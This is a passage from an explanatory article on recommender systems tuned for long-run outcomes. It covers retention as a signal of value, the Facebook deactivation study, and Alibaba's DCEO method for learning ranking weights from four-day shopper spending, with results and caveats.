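The early results at Facebook and YouTube are a reason to judge a feed over months instead of weeks. Many companies go further and treat retention as the best available sign that people value a product. Jonathan Stray, who co-organised the workshop on ranking signals, told Tech Policy Press that people who return to a product over months or years probably get some value from it.

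People may get something of value from a platform and still be better off using it less. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their subjective well-being rose. After the experiment ended, they continued to use Facebook much less than the others did.

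People wanted Facebook less after a month away, which suggests that their past visits hadn't simply reflected what it was worth to them. They may have lost the habit of visiting, or discovered alternatives they hadn't known they would like. Either way, whether a person returns tomorrow depends partly on whether they visited today. A platform that learns from return visits would count some of this effect as value, as the model by Agarwal and colleagues does when a habit fades slowly.

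The experiment is limited evidence about recommenders. It removed all of Facebook, including messages from friends and event invitations, so it doesn't show that a ranking that raises retention lowers well-being. Participants also left while most of their friends stayed. If everyone had left together, they would have missed less on Facebook and might have found it easier to meet their friends.

Averages can also hide harm. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. A feed full of diet videos could keep average retention steady while harming people with eating disorders. They cite work at YouTube that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, a reduction that would barely change the average over all users.

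### Learning the weights from a later outcome

A company that is satisfied with a long-run measure still has to turn it into scores for single items. Staff at the workshop had rules of thumb that longer comments tend to matter more for retention than short ones, and that saving an item or following its author tends to matter more than a like. Newer systems are designed to learn the weight of each action from data.

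Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DCEO*, describe one that Alibaba uses in shopping search. Its target is how much a shopper spends over four days, starting on the day of the search. Other models already supply 17 short-term predictions for each product, such as the probability of a click or of a purchase above a certain price. The new system learns how to combine them:

1. A small network takes in facts about the shopper and the search, and produces 17 weights that add up to 1.
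2. The weighted sum of the predictions gives each product a score. The system averages the scores of everything the shopper saw that day and adjusts this average to what it would be after 100 products.
3. A second network learns to predict four-day spending from the shopper's details and the average score.
4. Training changes the weights to maximise the *increase* in predicted spending when the average score goes up by 5%.

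A system trained only to reach high predicted spending could choose weights that pick out shoppers who would spend a lot whatever they saw. In offline tests, the second network estimated that a 5% higher score would raise spending by 5.3% with the full method and 2.2% with the simpler one.

These percentages are the system's own estimates, learned from past behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues warn that unrecorded differences between shoppers could bias them. Most of the improvement also seems to come from a second training objective, which puts shoppers' average scores in the same order as their spending after allowing for their details. That objective alone gave 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for the increase in step 4 alone.

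The learned weights depend heavily on the goal. The table shows three of the 17.

| Goal over four days | Click | Purchase above 10, after a click | Purchase above 1,000, after a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clicks | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Number of purchases | 0.531 | 0.256 | 0.000 |
| Amount spent | 0.404 | 0.154 | 0.205 |

When the goal was spending, lengthening the period from one day to three raised the weight on clicks from 0.331 to 0.417. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that browsing leads to later spending. At four days the weight was 0.404, so the trend may not continue.

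A 41-day live test compared ranking with the learned score to ranking with an ordinary prediction of sales value. Sales value and clicks were each 0.36% higher with the learned score, and purchases were 0.12% higher, though the paper gives no confidence intervals. The live result is better evidence than the offline estimates because it includes any change in how much people used the search.

Alibaba's method adds one term to the ranking formula and leaves the 17 predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't recover information those predictions lack. They also describe other teams' methods that pass information about later outcomes deeper into the system. AURO uses the time until a user's next session as a reward and assigns credit for it to earlier ranking decisions. IURO links the representations of individual items to whether the user came back, so training it could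 change what the model stores about those items.

None of this makes four-day spending a better outcome to use, because spending doesn't show whether shoppers were glad of what they bought. Four days is also short for a measure called long-term value, since the reversals at YouTube and Facebook took far longer to appear.
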